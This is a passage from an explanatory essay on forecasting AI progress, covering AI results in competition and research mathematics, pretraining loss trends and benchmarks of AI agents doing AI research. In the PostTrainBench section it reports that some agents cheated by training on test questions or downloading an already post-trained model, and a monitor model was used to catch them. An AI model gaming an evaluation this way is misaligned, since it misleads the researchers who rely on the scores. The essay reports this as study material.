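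AlphaGo Zero learned in a similar way, but it started from random moves, whereas R1-Zero started from a pretrained model. A network that produced random text would almost never reach a right answer, so it would have almost no successes to learn from. Trial and reward worked on mathematics only because the pretrained model was already right some of the time.

Scaling up pretraining alone had much less effect on this kind of problem. In February 2025 OpenAI released GPT-4.5, its largest model at the time. It scored 36.7% on the same competition, while o3-mini, a small reasoning model, scored 87.3%. GPT-4.5 disappointed people who expected a bigger model to bring another leap like GPT-4, but those who concluded that progress had stalled were wrong.

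### Forecasts for competition mathematics

The best-documented forecasting failure concerns MATH, a benchmark of high-school competition problems. The computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt, whose group created it, commissioned forecasts in August 2021, when the best AI score was 6.9%. At least one person had told the group that the benchmark was pointless because it was so far beyond what AI could do. Professional forecasters, competing for a $5,000 prize pool on each question, predicted 12.7% by the end of June 2022 and a little over 50% by June 2025. Steinhardt found the second figure surprisingly high.

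The 2022 result was 50.3%, according to Steinhardt's *AI Forecasting: One Year In* (2022). The forecasters had expected that much progress to take almost four years, and it took less than one. Google published the result on the day the forecasts came due, so their 2022 forecast would have looked much better if Google had waited a day. But they would still have been wrong by about three years about when the score would pass 50%.

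Other respected forecasters also underestimated progress on MATH. Steinhardt had paid Samotsvety, a group with a strong record, to forecast the score for 2026. Samotsvety gave about a 75% chance that it would still be below 50.3% then, four years after a model actually reached that score. Eli Lifland, another respected forecaster, said the contest's software had limited how much uncertainty he could express, but he thought the result would very likely have been above his 95th percentile even without that limit.

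Google got its result with an existing kind of network. The general-purpose PaLM model scored 8.8% on MATH. Google trained it further on scientific papers and web pages containing mathematics, and had it write out its working, which raised the score to 33.6%. Letting the model attempt each problem many times and taking the most common answer raised the score to 50.3%. Several modest improvements can therefore add up to what looks from outside like one large breakthrough.

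Steinhardt's contest also included forecasts that were too optimistic. One benchmark tested image recognition on pictures that an opponent had slightly changed to fool the program. The forecasters predicted a score of 70.4% for June 2022, but progress was somewhat slower. This benchmark also has clear right answers, so being able to check answers doesn't guarantee fast progress.

Forecasters can also adjust after a surprise. In July 2022 Steinhardt predicted the next year's scores himself, and he reported the outcome in *AI Forecasting: Two Years In* (2023). The MATH score was at the 41st percentile of his forecast and the MMLU score at the 66th, both close to his median.

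### Gold at the Olympiad, and milestones that came late

The International Mathematical Olympiad gives some of the world's best high-school students six problems over two days and requires written proofs. In early 2022 Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky, two AI safety researchers who disagree about how suddenly AI will advance, published their odds that an AI would win gold by 2025. Christiano gave it 8% and Yudkowsky at least 16%. In a Forecasting Research Institute tournament that year, AI experts put the chance at 8.6% and generalist forecasters with strong records at 2.3%.

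In July 2025, models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each solved five of the six problems, enough for gold. Mathematicians were shocked, and few had expected AI to get so good so quickly, according to Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026). Yet Google DeepMind's systems had come within one point of gold a year earlier. Events with an 8% chance sometimes happen, so the Olympiad result alone doesn't prove that Christiano's forecast was bad. Together with the MATH result, though, it suggests that forecasters were underestimating AI's progress in mathematics.

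Forecasters have overestimated AI progress in other areas. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* compared the median dates from a survey of AI researchers with what had happened by the time it was written. The researchers had expected AI to match humans at telephone banking by 2022 and fluent amateurs at translation by 2023. The article judged that neither had happened, though it acknowledged that such grading is hard and subjective. People probably disagree more about what counts as translating well than about whether a mathematical answer is right, so it is harder to be sure that milestones of this kind were missed.

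### The open problems of 2026

Winning Olympiad gold didn't show that AI could do research, because Olympiad problems have known solutions. Evidence that it could came the following summer. In July 2026 an AI model resolved the Jacobian conjecture, which had been open since 1939, and mathematicians had verified the result by the next morning (Fortune, 2026). On August 1 OpenAI published ten results on long-standing problems in mathematics and theoretical computer science. According to the announcement, quoted in The Algorithmic Bridge's *The month AI conquered math*, finding all ten would have cost about $2,000 at the prices OpenAI charged for its public model Sol. In September OpenAI solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the equations of fluid flow that carries a million-dollar prize.

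On October 6, OpenAI released 722 papers on 372 open problems, described in *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026). OpenAI counted 63% of the problems as fully solved and another 27% as solved in special cases. About four in ten came with a complete proof in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every logical step. By October 10, OpenAI had withdrawn three proofs and repaired fourteen, which Leech and colleagues consider normal for frontier mathematics. The average result took the equivalent of three hours of computing on OpenAI's public service.

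OpenAI had given its model about 4,000 problems, so the release left out more than nine in ten of them. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI claims to have solved hundreds of long-standing maths problems* (2026) points out that the company published no data on which problems the model failed to solve. Without that data, it is hard to tell whether the model failed at random or had a particular weakness.

It is also hard to infer a rate of progress from a list of solved problems. In August, METR's *Q: How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026) found that mathematics was probably speeding up, but could not quantify the change. Researchers in some areas were posting twice as many papers as they had less than a year earlier, but the number of papers is weak evidence of their value.

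djbinder (2026), in *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, got round some of this by ranking open problems by how often papers mention them and then counting how many of the top 100 people or AI systems had resolved. In the six months to early December 2026, the number was 32. That is more than in the whole period from 1992 to 2025, when the best single year had four. Because the list reflects what mathematicians write about, an AI company can't improve the count by choosing easy problems. The ranking measures attention rather than difficulty, however, and a problem can be famous without being especially deep.

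Among the 300 most-discussed problems, counterexamples made up a fifth of the AI results, compared with a quarter of the human results over the previous decade. So the count also weakens the suspicion that AI mostly finds counterexamples, which might need only a long search instead of a general argument.

### The Riemann hypothesis

The most famous problem on any such list was the Riemann hypothesis, which Bernhard Riemann proposed in 1859. It concerns prime numbers, which become rarer as numbers get larger. A formula estimates how many primes there are below a number x, and if the hypothesis is true, the estimate is never wrong by much more than the square root of x. For x equal to 10 quadrillion, that is roughly 100 million.

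One of OpenAI's October papers proved a weaker version, in which the error is at most roughly x to the power 7/8. For the same x, this allows an error of about 100 trillion. Nobody had proved such a limit with any fixed power below 1, and many mathematicians had not expected one without a proof of the full hypothesis. Six weeks later, on November 20, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, published a proof of the full hypothesis that he had found with the company's Claude models. The proof filled 17 million lines of Lean, and two independent groups confirmed it the next day. People soon shortened it to 300,000 lines, and then to 76,000, according to Defector's *If AI Can Kill Math, Can It Kill Something More Important?*.

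The mathematician Jonathan Keating told Hindustan Times, in *AI has conquered mathematics’ greatest challenge*, that the October proof used many ideas that people had toyed with but not managed to put together. His first impression was that the November proof worked quite differently. Terence Tao, a leading mathematician, had said in March that proving the hypothesis would need a new type of mathematics or a new connection between separate areas. So AI may now be producing new ideas as well as combining old ones, though mathematicians will need months to work out how new the ideas are.

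Forecasters again expected the result much later than it came. A week before the announcement, the forecasting site Metaculus put the likely date of a resolution at 2035, and in July it had been in the 2040s. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, notes that many users don't update their forecasts, so the real expectation was probably somewhat earlier than 2035. He also cites a list of failed predictions that includes one from Tao, who said 35 days before the proof that the problem needed something beyond current AI and suggested "maybe 2050".

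Tao told Live Science, in *AI is solving 'impossible' math problems*, that within a few years AI would sweep through thousands of conjectures and solve some high-profile ones. He was right about the general trend but expected the hardest problem to be solved decades later than it was. At least one person made a better forecast. In December 2024, Matt Schwartz bet the mathematician Daniel Litt, at even odds, that someone would prove the hypothesis by the end of 2026.

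Opinion may now have swung too far the other way. After the proof, the estimated chance on real-money markets that someone would settle P versus NP before 2028 rose from 5% to more than 50%. P versus NP is the question of whether every problem whose answer is easy to check is also easy to solve. Mowshowitz thought 5% was too low but considered the new estimate an overreaction, even though he expects rapid progress.

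Anthropic published Claude's proof of a 1979 conjecture by the computer scientist Leslie Valiant. Researchers regard the conjecture as a warm-up for P versus NP. The Russian news site Nakanune.ru reported in *ИИ решил еще две важные математические задачи* (2026) that researchers at Google and the University of Illinois used Gemini to prove that eight smaller copies of any three-dimensional convex shape are enough to cover it. Mathematicians had proved the two-dimensional version in 1955.

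### Research without a checkable answer

Mathematics suits AI partly because an AI system can be wrong most of the time and still be useful. A model can propose thousands of arguments, and Lean will reject every one that contains a faulty step, as Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems* explains. People still have to make sure that the statement Lean checked is the one they meant. An AI system that searches hard for anything a checker will accept is also good at finding the checker's mistakes. At the end of November, a volunteer project called Left to Solve reported 2,616 solutions in a few days, including some correct proofs of wrongly stated questions, according to Tom's Guide's *AI agents reportedly solved more than 2,600 math problems in a weekend*.

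Success hasn't depended entirely on automatic checking. The Olympiad models of 2025 wrote their proofs in ordinary language, and human graders marked them. Alexander Wei, who led OpenAI's work on its model, said that this required going beyond rewards for clear-cut answers. However, experts generally agree on whether a written proof is correct, even when no program can mark it, but they agree much less about whether a research question is worth five years of work.

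Defector's essay predicts that AI will have the most trouble in fields that depend on evidence from the world, because a theory of physics can be consistent and still be false. It mentions an OpenAI researcher who used 400 million tokens without producing a realistic quantum theory of gravity. One failure on one of the hardest problems in physics is weak evidence, particularly as the model that produced the October results had also failed on most of its mathematics problems. But the general argument seems right, since faster reasoning doesn't shorten the wait for experimental results.

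Some critics say that counting solved problems is the wrong way to measure progress, even in mathematics. Peter Woit, a mathematical physicist at Columbia University, argues in *Slopocalypse* (2026) that mathematicians reward one another for solving problems only as a proxy for the new understanding they really want. After the Navier–Stokes result, 28 winners of the Fields Medal, the highest honour in mathematics, warned in an open letter that AI companies could close off lines of inquiry without producing new techniques or questions. Alpöge admitted that he wasn't yet expert in the parts of the Riemann proof that Claude had worked out. This lack of understanding is a serious loss for mathematics, but it matters less for an intelligence explosion, because engineers can use a better training method before anyone understands why it works.

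Choosing good questions matters more. The Russian academician Alexei Khokhlov told Nakanune.ru that AI systems still only solve problems that people have set, and that nobody knows whether they can formulate scientific problems of their own. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* raises the possibility that the ability behind the Riemann proof doesn't extend far beyond mathematics and code, in which case the same models might prove the hardest theorems but still struggle with tasks such as planning a wedding.

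The 2026 results narrow the doubt somewhat. Alpöge chose the general approach to the Riemann hypothesis, but OpenAI says it produced nearly all its October results with simple prompts, which left the model to find its own approach to each problem. Choosing an approach takes judgement that people had often called a matter of taste. OpenAI's staff still chose the 4,000 problems, and each came with a precise statement of what would count as an answer. A researcher who starts with only a vague sense that something in a field is wrong has neither a chosen problem nor such a statement, and no result from 2026 tests how well AI would do in that position.

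## Breakthroughs, effort and the calendar: three ways to date what is coming

John McCarthy, the computer scientist who named artificial intelligence, liked to state the distance to human-level AI in people and projects instead of years. In the best-known version of his remark, AI needs 1.7 Einsteins and 0.3 of a Manhattan Project, though the numbers vary between retellings. He made the point seriously in *What is Artificial Intelligence?*, a question-and-answer piece he last revised in 2007. He wrote that most AI researchers thought the field needed fundamental new ideas, so nobody could predict when machines would reach human-level intelligence.

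An Einstein stands for an idea that might come next month or in fifty years. A Manhattan Project stands for work that people already know how to organise, so more money and staff should finish it sooner. McCarthy concluded that the date was unknowable. The same starting point can also lead to a more exciting conclusion, that an intelligence explosion may be much closer than forecasts in years suggest:

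1. At least one engineering breakthrough still separates today's AI from the point at which its progress keeps accelerating by itself.
2. Only a few such breakthroughs are missing.
3. Nobody can tell from past trends when a breakthrough will come.
4. Therefore the number of missing breakthroughs is a better measure of the distance than a number of years.

The conclusion needs one more premise, which is that people can count missing breakthroughs better than they can guess dates.

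An intelligence explosion may not need another breakthrough. Naam doubts that the feedback loop will run away without a major conceptual one, but in the growth equations, ordinary improvements can strengthen the loop until it sustains itself. Language models have advanced through both breakthroughs and ordinary improvements. The transformer and the training of reasoning models by trial and reward were new methods that opened up new kinds of task. Google's surprising 2022 result on competition mathematics came from several modest improvements, none of which would have looked like a breakthrough.

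The claim that only a few breakthroughs are missing is harder to test, because there is no agreed list of them. Candidates include a way of learning from far less data and the judgement to choose a research direction. Patel (2026), in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, says he has argued for a year and a half that AI models lack basic learning capabilities, which makes them less productive at real jobs. These may be three separate problems or aspects of the same one.

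Experts have also been wrong about what was missing, as Terence Tao was about the Riemann hypothesis. So a count of missing breakthroughs is also a forecast, and it is not clearly more reliable than a predicted date.

Single breakthroughs are hard to predict, but Hiroshi Yamashita's trend line for Go was off by only about a year, even though it depended on methods nobody had yet invented. To understand how a date can be predictable when the ideas behind it aren't, we need to consider what produces the ideas.

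### Years or effort

We can measure progress in years, in effort (such as hours of research or compute used), or in breakthroughs. If effort grows at a steady rate and keeps producing breakthroughs at a steady rate, all three measures give much the same forecast. The forecasts diverge when effort suddenly grows faster or slower, or when ideas become easier or harder to find.

The best evidence on whether progress depends more on years or on effort comes from manufacturing. Under the general form of Moore's law, the cost of a technology falls by a fixed percentage every year. Under Wright's law, which an aircraft engineer proposed in 1936, the cost falls by a fixed percentage every time cumulative production doubles. Béla Nagy, J. Doyne Farmer and colleagues compared these and other rules in *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (2013). For each of 62 technologies, they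 used early data to forecast later costs, then checked the forecasts against what happened. Wright's law did best, but Moore's law was close behind.

The two laws did about equally well because production of most of the technologies had grown exponentially. Suppose production doubles every two years and each doubling cuts the cost by 20%. Both laws then predict a 20% fall every two years. If production starts to double every year, Wright's law predicts a 20% fall every year, while Moore's law still predicts 20% every two years. If production stalls, costs stop falling under Wright's law and keep falling under Moore's.

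Effort in AI has been growing extremely fast. OpenAI's spending on compute, for example, more than tripled each year from 2022 to 2025. Anyone who extrapolates a trend in AI progress by calendar year is therefore assuming that effort will keep growing this fast. The dates they get will be too early if investors lose patience, and too late if AI suddenly starts doing most of the research.

Whether AI progress seems to be speeding up can depend on whether it is measured against time or spending. The economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas, whose work Noahpinion summarises, found that progress has accelerated over time but that each unit of it has cost more than the last, so spending has had diminishing returns.

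Tom Davidson made this dependence explicit in a 2021 report on semi-informative priors for the funder Open Philanthropy. He asked how likely a person should think human-level AI is if they know only how long, or how hard, people have tried to build it. He treated the work as a series of trials that could each succeed, and after each failure he slightly lowered the chance he gave the next one.

In one version, a trial is a calendar year. If the chance of success was 1 in 300 in 1956, when the field began, 65 years of failure lowered it to 1 in 365 for 2021. The chance of success by 2036 is then about 4%. In other versions, a trial is a fixed proportional increase in total research or in the compute used to train AI. Those versions gave higher chances because the field was growing so quickly that the fifteen years to 2036 would contain far more trials than usual. If the number of researchers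 grows by 10% a year, for example, the field does as much research in about the next seven years as in its whole history. Davidson's overall estimate for 2036 was about 8%.

These percentages are now of little use as forecasts, because Davidson deliberately left out any evidence of how close AI looked, and a great deal of such evidence has appeared since 2021. They still show that the same history of failure supports quite different forecasts, depending on whether it is counted as 65 years or as a small amount of effort compared with what is still to come.

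### If three breakthroughs are missing

Suppose that exactly three breakthroughs are missing and that they arrive at random, one every four years on average. The expected wait for all three is 12 years, but there is about a one in eight chance that they all arrive within five years, and about the same chance that they take more than twenty.

People who say an early breakthrough could shorten the wait should add that a late one could lengthen it. If the first arrives after one year instead of four, the expected total falls from 12 years to nine. If four years pass without a breakthrough, all three are still missing, and the expected total rises to 16.

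If AI doubles the rate of discovery from the start, the expected wait halves to six years. If AI becomes that useful only after the first breakthrough, the wait is 4 + 2 + 2, or eight years. If each breakthrough doubles the rate, the wait is 4 + 2 + 1, or seven years. More than half of that time passes before the first breakthrough, so progress could look slow until shortly before the end.

These figures assume we know that three breakthroughs are needed. At the original rate, the expected wait is four years if only one is needed and 24 years if six are. Uncertainty about the number needed therefore matters about as much as the randomness in when each one arrives.

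If breakthroughs depend on effort, and effort is growing, the range of likely dates is earlier and narrower. Suppose each breakthrough takes, on average, four years of work at today's level, and effort doubles every two years. The middle 80% of outcomes then runs from about 2.7 to 6.1 years, instead of from four to 21. A field that needs twice as much work as expected doesn't have to wait twice as long, because the work goes much faster by then. Even if each breakthrough took twice as much effort as the one before, the expected total of 28 years of work at today's level would take a little under seven years.

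So rapid growth in effort makes the date earlier and easier to predict. This may be why trend lines have often been more accurate than the judgement of people who knew which ideas were missing. But the prediction holds only while effort keeps growing, and only if more effort helps find the missing ideas. Going from two hundred people to twenty thousand may not bring the answer much sooner if they all share a mistaken assumption.

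### A few leaps or many small steps

The usefulness of counting breakthroughs depends on how much past progress came from them. If most of it came from thousands of small improvements, the number of breakthroughs still needed is a poor measure of how far away an intelligence explosion is.

Anson Ho and colleagues at Epoch AI and MIT estimated the overall pace in *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), using more than 200 test results from models published between 2012 and 2023. They found that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance halved about every eight months, with a likely range of five to 14 months. Growth in compute still contributed more to the improvement over those years than better algorithms did. Because the estimate comes from fitting a curve to many different models, it is much more reliable for the total gain than for the sources of that gain.

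*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), by Hans Gundlach and colleagues, examines where gains in algorithmic efficiency came from. The researchers started from an estimate, based on Ho's work, that algorithms became 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. They then trained small models with and without the main innovations of the period. Together, the innovations they tested improved efficiency by less than a factor of ten. Others described in the research literature might contribute another factor of ten, which would still leave most of the 22,000-fold gain unexplained.

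Much of the difference depended on scale. Gundlach and colleagues compared transformers with the older networks that read text one word at a time, and found that the transformer's advantage grows with training compute. When they extrapolated this to the largest models of 2023, they could account for an efficiency gain of about 6,900-fold, most of it from the switch to the transformer. Many of the other innovations saved about the same proportion of compute at every size they tested.

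Suppose, for example, that a new method needs half as much compute as the old one in a small model, and that its efficiency advantage doubles every time training compute grows tenfold. After compute has grown ten-thousandfold, the new method is 32 times as efficient as the old one, without any new ideas.

This supports the people who count breakthroughs, since one change of design seems to have mattered more than all the smaller changes around it. But breakthroughs are hard to count as they happen. The transformer was introduced in 2017 as a better way to translate sentences, and most of its value appeared later, as companies built larger models. The next breakthrough may already be in a published paper that nobody has tried at a large enough scale.

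If the largest gains from algorithms appear only as compute grows, then some recorded software progress depended on new hardware. That would make a software-driven explosion harder, because the stock of chips would stay fixed and AI researchers would have to find methods that help at the scale they already have.

Better training data accounts for another large share. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models using every combination of model design and public data from different years between 2019 and 2025. They scored the models on ten fairly easy benchmarks. Better data reduced the compute needed for a given score 12-fold, and better model designs reduced it 3.7-fold. The combined reduction is about 44-fold, or a doubling of efficiency every 13 months. This is slower than Ho's estimate, as we would expect if Gundlach and colleagues are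 right about small models, though Ho's study measured performance differently.

Most of the data improvements were unglamorous. The 2019 collection held about nine billion tokens from web pages that Reddit users had linked to and voted for. By 2025 the public collections drew on the whole internet, and trained filters picked out the pages most likely to improve a model. Patel and Han think model design still mattered, mainly because it let companies use more compute by preventing very large training runs from becoming unstable, running out of memory or taking far too long.

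If steady work on data has been the main source of gains, that source could run out with no earlier sign in the trend line. Developers have only one internet to draw on, and filtering it again will eventually stop helping. Companies already train on text written by models, but Patel and Han did not test how far this can replace human writing. They have no reason to think it will fail. If it does, pretraining, which has so far mostly needed steady work, will need a new idea to keep improving.

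### OpenAI's loss record

Outsiders have usually had to judge pretraining from finished products. In November 2026, OpenAI published its own pretraining record in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, a post by its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. He offered the record as a possible basis for limits that all the leading companies could agree on. It is also the best public evidence of how fast the underlying models have been improving.

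The record gives each model's pretraining loss on a part of OpenAI's code that the company keeps out of training. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains that this loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to each token that actually came next, averaged over all tokens in the text.

GPT-3.5, the model behind the original ChatGPT, had a loss of about 0.99. GPT-4 reached about 0.91, and the model that began to produce major mathematical results in 2026 reached about 0.76. These losses correspond to typical probabilities of 37%, 40% and 47% for the correct token. The differences compound over longer texts, so for a passage of 100 tokens, the model at 0.76 gives the real text a probability about three million times higher than GPT-4 does.

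In the METR analysis *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) fitted two straight lines to the 13 models in the record. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, 7.1 times as fast.

OpenAI's Pachocki attributes this acceleration mainly to long-term investments in research and compute, and only a smaller part of it to automation, although the start of an intelligence explosion might look similar. He adds that AI has made meaningful contributions to the design of the most recent models.

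The forum commenter gw (2026) gives a fuller version of the ordinary explanation in *gw's Shortform*. OpenAI had reportedly failed to scale up pretraining for about two years. Its president, Greg Brockman, described the model that arrived around March 2026 as two years of research coming to fruition at once. On this account, the company fixed its problems, applied a backlog of human ideas, and then quickly trained larger models on chips it already had.

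The older figures fit this account. In OpenAI's 2020 experiments, a tenfold increase in compute reduced loss by about 11%. By that rule, a company would reduce loss by 0.022 a year if it increased its compute about 1.6-fold annually, and OpenAI's spending on compute was growing more than twice as fast. The rule was measured on different text, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that the years before 2026 were unusually slow. From GPT-4's release in early 2023 to the second half of 2026, loss fell by an average of about 0.04 a year, which is about twice the earlier rate rather than seven times.

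Raschka would like to see the same chart with training compute instead of the date on the horizontal axis, which would help settle the question. If loss also started to fall faster per unit of compute, better methods must be responsible, whether people or AI found them. Otherwise, the company just trained larger models.

Toby Ord has a different worry, that the bend could partly be an artefact of the measurement. OpenAI tests its models on code, and recent models train on more code than older ones did, so they may have improved more at predicting code than at everything else. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, checked whether the type of text matters by measuring the loss of 19 reasoning models that anyone can download on code, on web text and on a mixture of other material. The three measures rose and fell together, and switching between them hardly changed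 his results. This makes Ord's worry less serious but doesn't remove it, because the sample included none of OpenAI's leading closed models and the text in OpenAI's test comes from a single company's codebase.

Loss also does not reflect breakthroughs that come after pretraining, such as reinforcement learning for reasoning models, the most important new method of 2024. The Anthropic co-founder Jared Kaplan, who replied to Pachocki by publishing his own company's loss curve, stresses in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that pretraining loss does not depend on reinforcement learning. OpenAI's GPT-4o and its reasoning model o3 had almost the same loss, 0.904 and 0.902, but scored 127 and 149 on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, according to IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, a Chinese news report on Kaplan's post. GPT-4.5 had a clearly lower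 loss than o3, 0.876, but scored only 137. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, attributes much of o3's gain over GPT-4o to reinforcement learning.

Ivanov tried to measure how much AI progress comes from something other than lower pretraining loss. Among models with equally good pretraining, scores on the capabilities index still rose by about 6.9 points a year, compared with 13.3 points a year for the best downloadable models. So lower loss explains about half of the progress in those models. He is unsure whether the same holds for the leading companies' private models.

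Pachocki expects more new abilities when loss reaches about 0.68 to 0.70, though he doesn't know what they will be. Falling to that range from 0.76 would take about five or six months at the rate since February 2026, or about three years at the earlier rate. The date therefore depends almost entirely on whether 2026 was the start of a new trend or the end of a backlog.

Equal drops in loss also need not mean equal gains in ability. No model can predict text perfectly, because some of what people write is unpredictable, and OpenAI doesn't know how low the loss can go. The fall from 0.91 to 0.76 would have covered almost half of the remaining distance if the floor for its code were 0.6, but less than a third if the floor were 0.4. Near the floor, further drops in loss would be tiny even if the models were becoming much more intelligent, so a flat curve would not prove that progress had stopped.

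### Will AI research go the way of mathematics?

OpenAI had been giving its models open problems in mathematics for more than a year. When it switched to the model with a loss of about 0.76, important results began to arrive one after another. Pachocki thinks something similar could happen in deep learning, with an "avalanche" of fundamental advances in pretraining conceivable as soon as 2027.

He argues that a field can contain many simple ideas that nobody has noticed. Deep learning has had many of these. Residual connections, now a standard part of language models, just add a layer's input to its output, yet people had worked on neural networks for decades before the idea caught on in 2015. An AI system that can search patiently through such possibilities might find in a year what would have taken people a decade.

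The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel goes further in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (2026). He expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, possibly within a couple of months, and the best experts in every field by 2030. Earlier in 2026 he would have said superintelligence was at least the better part of a decade away. The mathematics results helped change his mind, as did METR's finding that AI was already speeding up research at Anthropic.

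Patel thinks AI research rewards the same strengths that mathematics does, in passages that Noahpinion quotes. These are great persistence and an ability to connect ideas from neighbouring fields. AI research also has results that a computer can check, so models can practise it thousands of times. And he estimates that an automated researcher would get through about 50 times as much work in a week as a person, because it would work ten times as fast and never stop. (Ten times the speed for 168 hours instead of 40 gives 42, which is close enough.)

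Pachocki himself partly raises the obvious objection that deep learning depends more on experiments than mathematics does. Thinking faster doesn't make an experiment finish sooner. If a project is half thinking and half waiting for results, a researcher who thinks 50 times as fast finishes it only about twice as fast. Using the extra thinking to choose better experiments might speed up the project more than that, but it would have to remove most of the waiting to get anywhere near 50 times.

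Being wrong can also waste more computing when ideas have to be tested by experiment. OpenAI's model failed on most of its mathematics problems, but the result was still a major success because a failed proof wastes only a few hours of computing. If one in ten ideas for a new training method works, a company has to run about ten tests for each success, which is fine for small tests but a serious problem if each one needs a large training run.

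The size of the tests depends on the kind of breakthrough. Patel and Han cite the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt's point that many past improvements in data look like things automated researchers could simply try and measure. Improvements like the transformer are harder to recognise because most of their value appears only at large scale. But Gundlach and colleagues found the transformer's growing advantage by training models of several modest sizes and comparing the trends. Automated researchers could do the same for thousands of other ideas and save the large runs for the few whose advantage seemed to grow with scale.

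This makes an avalanche in AI research plausible, though it would probably be less sudden than the one in mathematics. Nobody knows how many simple ideas people have missed. If there are only a few dozen good ones, AI might find them all within a year, and progress would speed up and then slow down until someone had a new kind of idea. If each discovery leads to several more, or makes the next AI system better at finding them, the rapid progress would continue. The run of results in mathematics is too recent to show which pattern is more common, even there.

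## Experiments on AI systems doing AI research

Since 2024, researchers have been directly testing how well AI can do AI research. Most of the tests use agents, which are language models that can run programs and carry out many steps without help. Agents now do well on research tasks that a program can score, but much worse when they have to judge whether an idea or a result is good.

### Research tasks with a score

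METR's RE-Bench (2024) set AI agents and human experts the same seven research-engineering problems, such as making code for graphics chips run faster. When both had two hours, the best agents scored about four times as high as the experts. With eight hours the experts were slightly ahead, and with 32 they scored about twice as high as the agents. METR has since suggested that agents can find only certain kinds of improvement, which they find faster than a person would before running out. If that is right, giving agents more time or running more copies may achieve less than we would expect from the huge number of copies.

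Another test, *PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026), covers all of post-training, the work developers do on a model after pretraining. Each agent received a small pretrained model, a benchmark on which to improve it, and ten hours on one powerful chip, but no training data or starter code. In one run, Claude Opus 4.5 had to train a Google model to write short Python programs. Its first attempt used about 200,000 examples and ran out of time after more than five hours. The agent then cut the examples to 20,000, fixed a missing file and eventually raised the score from 0 to 37.3%, for less than $5 in model fees.

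In March 2026, the best AI agent at post-training four small models, Claude Opus 4.6, raised their average score across seven benchmarks from 7.5% to 23.2%. The versions that the models' developers had post-trained scored 51.1%. Putting a few worked examples in the prompt was enough to raise the original models to 18.1%, so much of the agent's training may only have taught them how to lay out an answer.

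Agents did beat the developers on some narrow targets. On a test of calling software functions correctly, one agent got a Gemma model to 89%, while Google's own version scored 67%. But the agent was preparing the model for only that test, while Google wanted a model that could do many things. Some agents also cheated, by training on the test questions or by downloading a model the developer had already post-trained. Rank and colleagues used another AI model to look for cheating and scored the runs it caught as if the agent had done no training.

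Agents have improved quickly since then. The best score in the ICML version of *PostTrainBench* was 27.9%. In November, *TrainExplorer* (2026) reported 36.5% for an agent using OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on one of the four small models, compared with 44.8% for the developer's version. That agent closed about 79% of the gap between the untrained model and the developer's version, whereas Opus 4.6 had closed about 36% on average across all four. But the agent scored only 13.6% on creative writing, compared with 49.2% for the developer's version.

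Future scores may be harder to interpret. *Training LLM Agents to Automate LLM Post-Training with RSI-Dojo* (2026) describes a way to generate many post-training tasks for agents to learn from. Agents trained on these tasks may become better at post-training in general, or only at this kind of test.

### How long a task AI can complete

METR's time horizon puts very different models on one scale. METR pays skilled programmers and other specialists to do a set of tasks, mostly in software, and records how long they take. It then runs each AI model on the same tasks and fits a curve showing how the model's success rate falls as the tasks get longer. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%.

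The horizon measures the difficulty of tasks rather than how long the AI works on them, since AI usually finishes a task several times faster than a person would. Success also varies widely among tasks of similar length. GPT-5's horizon was a little over two hours in the original measurements. Among tasks of roughly that length, the model always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*.

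GPT-4 had a horizon of about four minutes in 2023, and OpenAI's o1 reached 40 minutes in December 2024. Claude Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours in February 2026 (Lee, 2026, *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*). From 2019 to 2025, the horizon doubled about every 196 days. When METR (2026) revised its tasks, it found a doubling time of 131 days since 2023 and 89 days since 2024. Doubling every 89 days multiplies the horizon by about 17 in a year, compared with less than four at the 196-day rate.

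Some of this acceleration may be due to how the test measures progress. With METR's older set of tasks, the doubling time since 2023 was 165 days. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, also found that tasks taking people two minutes are almost as hard for AI as tasks taking 30 minutes. A model's time horizon can therefore rise from 3 minutes to 30 with much less improvement than it needs to rise from 30 minutes to five hours. Leading models passed through the 3-to-30-minute range during 2024, which would have made progress look faster than it was.

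That can't explain what happened afterwards. Going from o1's 40 minutes to Opus 4.6's 12 hours took 14 months, a doubling every 3.4 months. METR's margin of error for Opus 4.6 runs from 5 to 66 hours, but even 5 hours would mean a doubling about every five months, still faster than the old trend. The evidence is weaker when the required success rate is 80% instead of 50%. Commenters on the forum post *METR Time Horizons* noticed that Opus 4.6 then falls roughly on the line through earlier models.

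The margins are so wide because METR needs tasks that the best models fail, and it has been running out of them. Only 31 of its 228 tasks in January 2026 would take a person eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on just five of those and estimated the times for the rest. With so few hard tasks, small choices in the analysis matter more. In March, METR (2026) corrected a mistake, which lowered the horizons of recent models by up to 20%. By May it was warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

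METR added much longer tasks in November, and *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presented the new results. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reported that GPT-6 Astra could complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon was still doubling about every 3.6 months.

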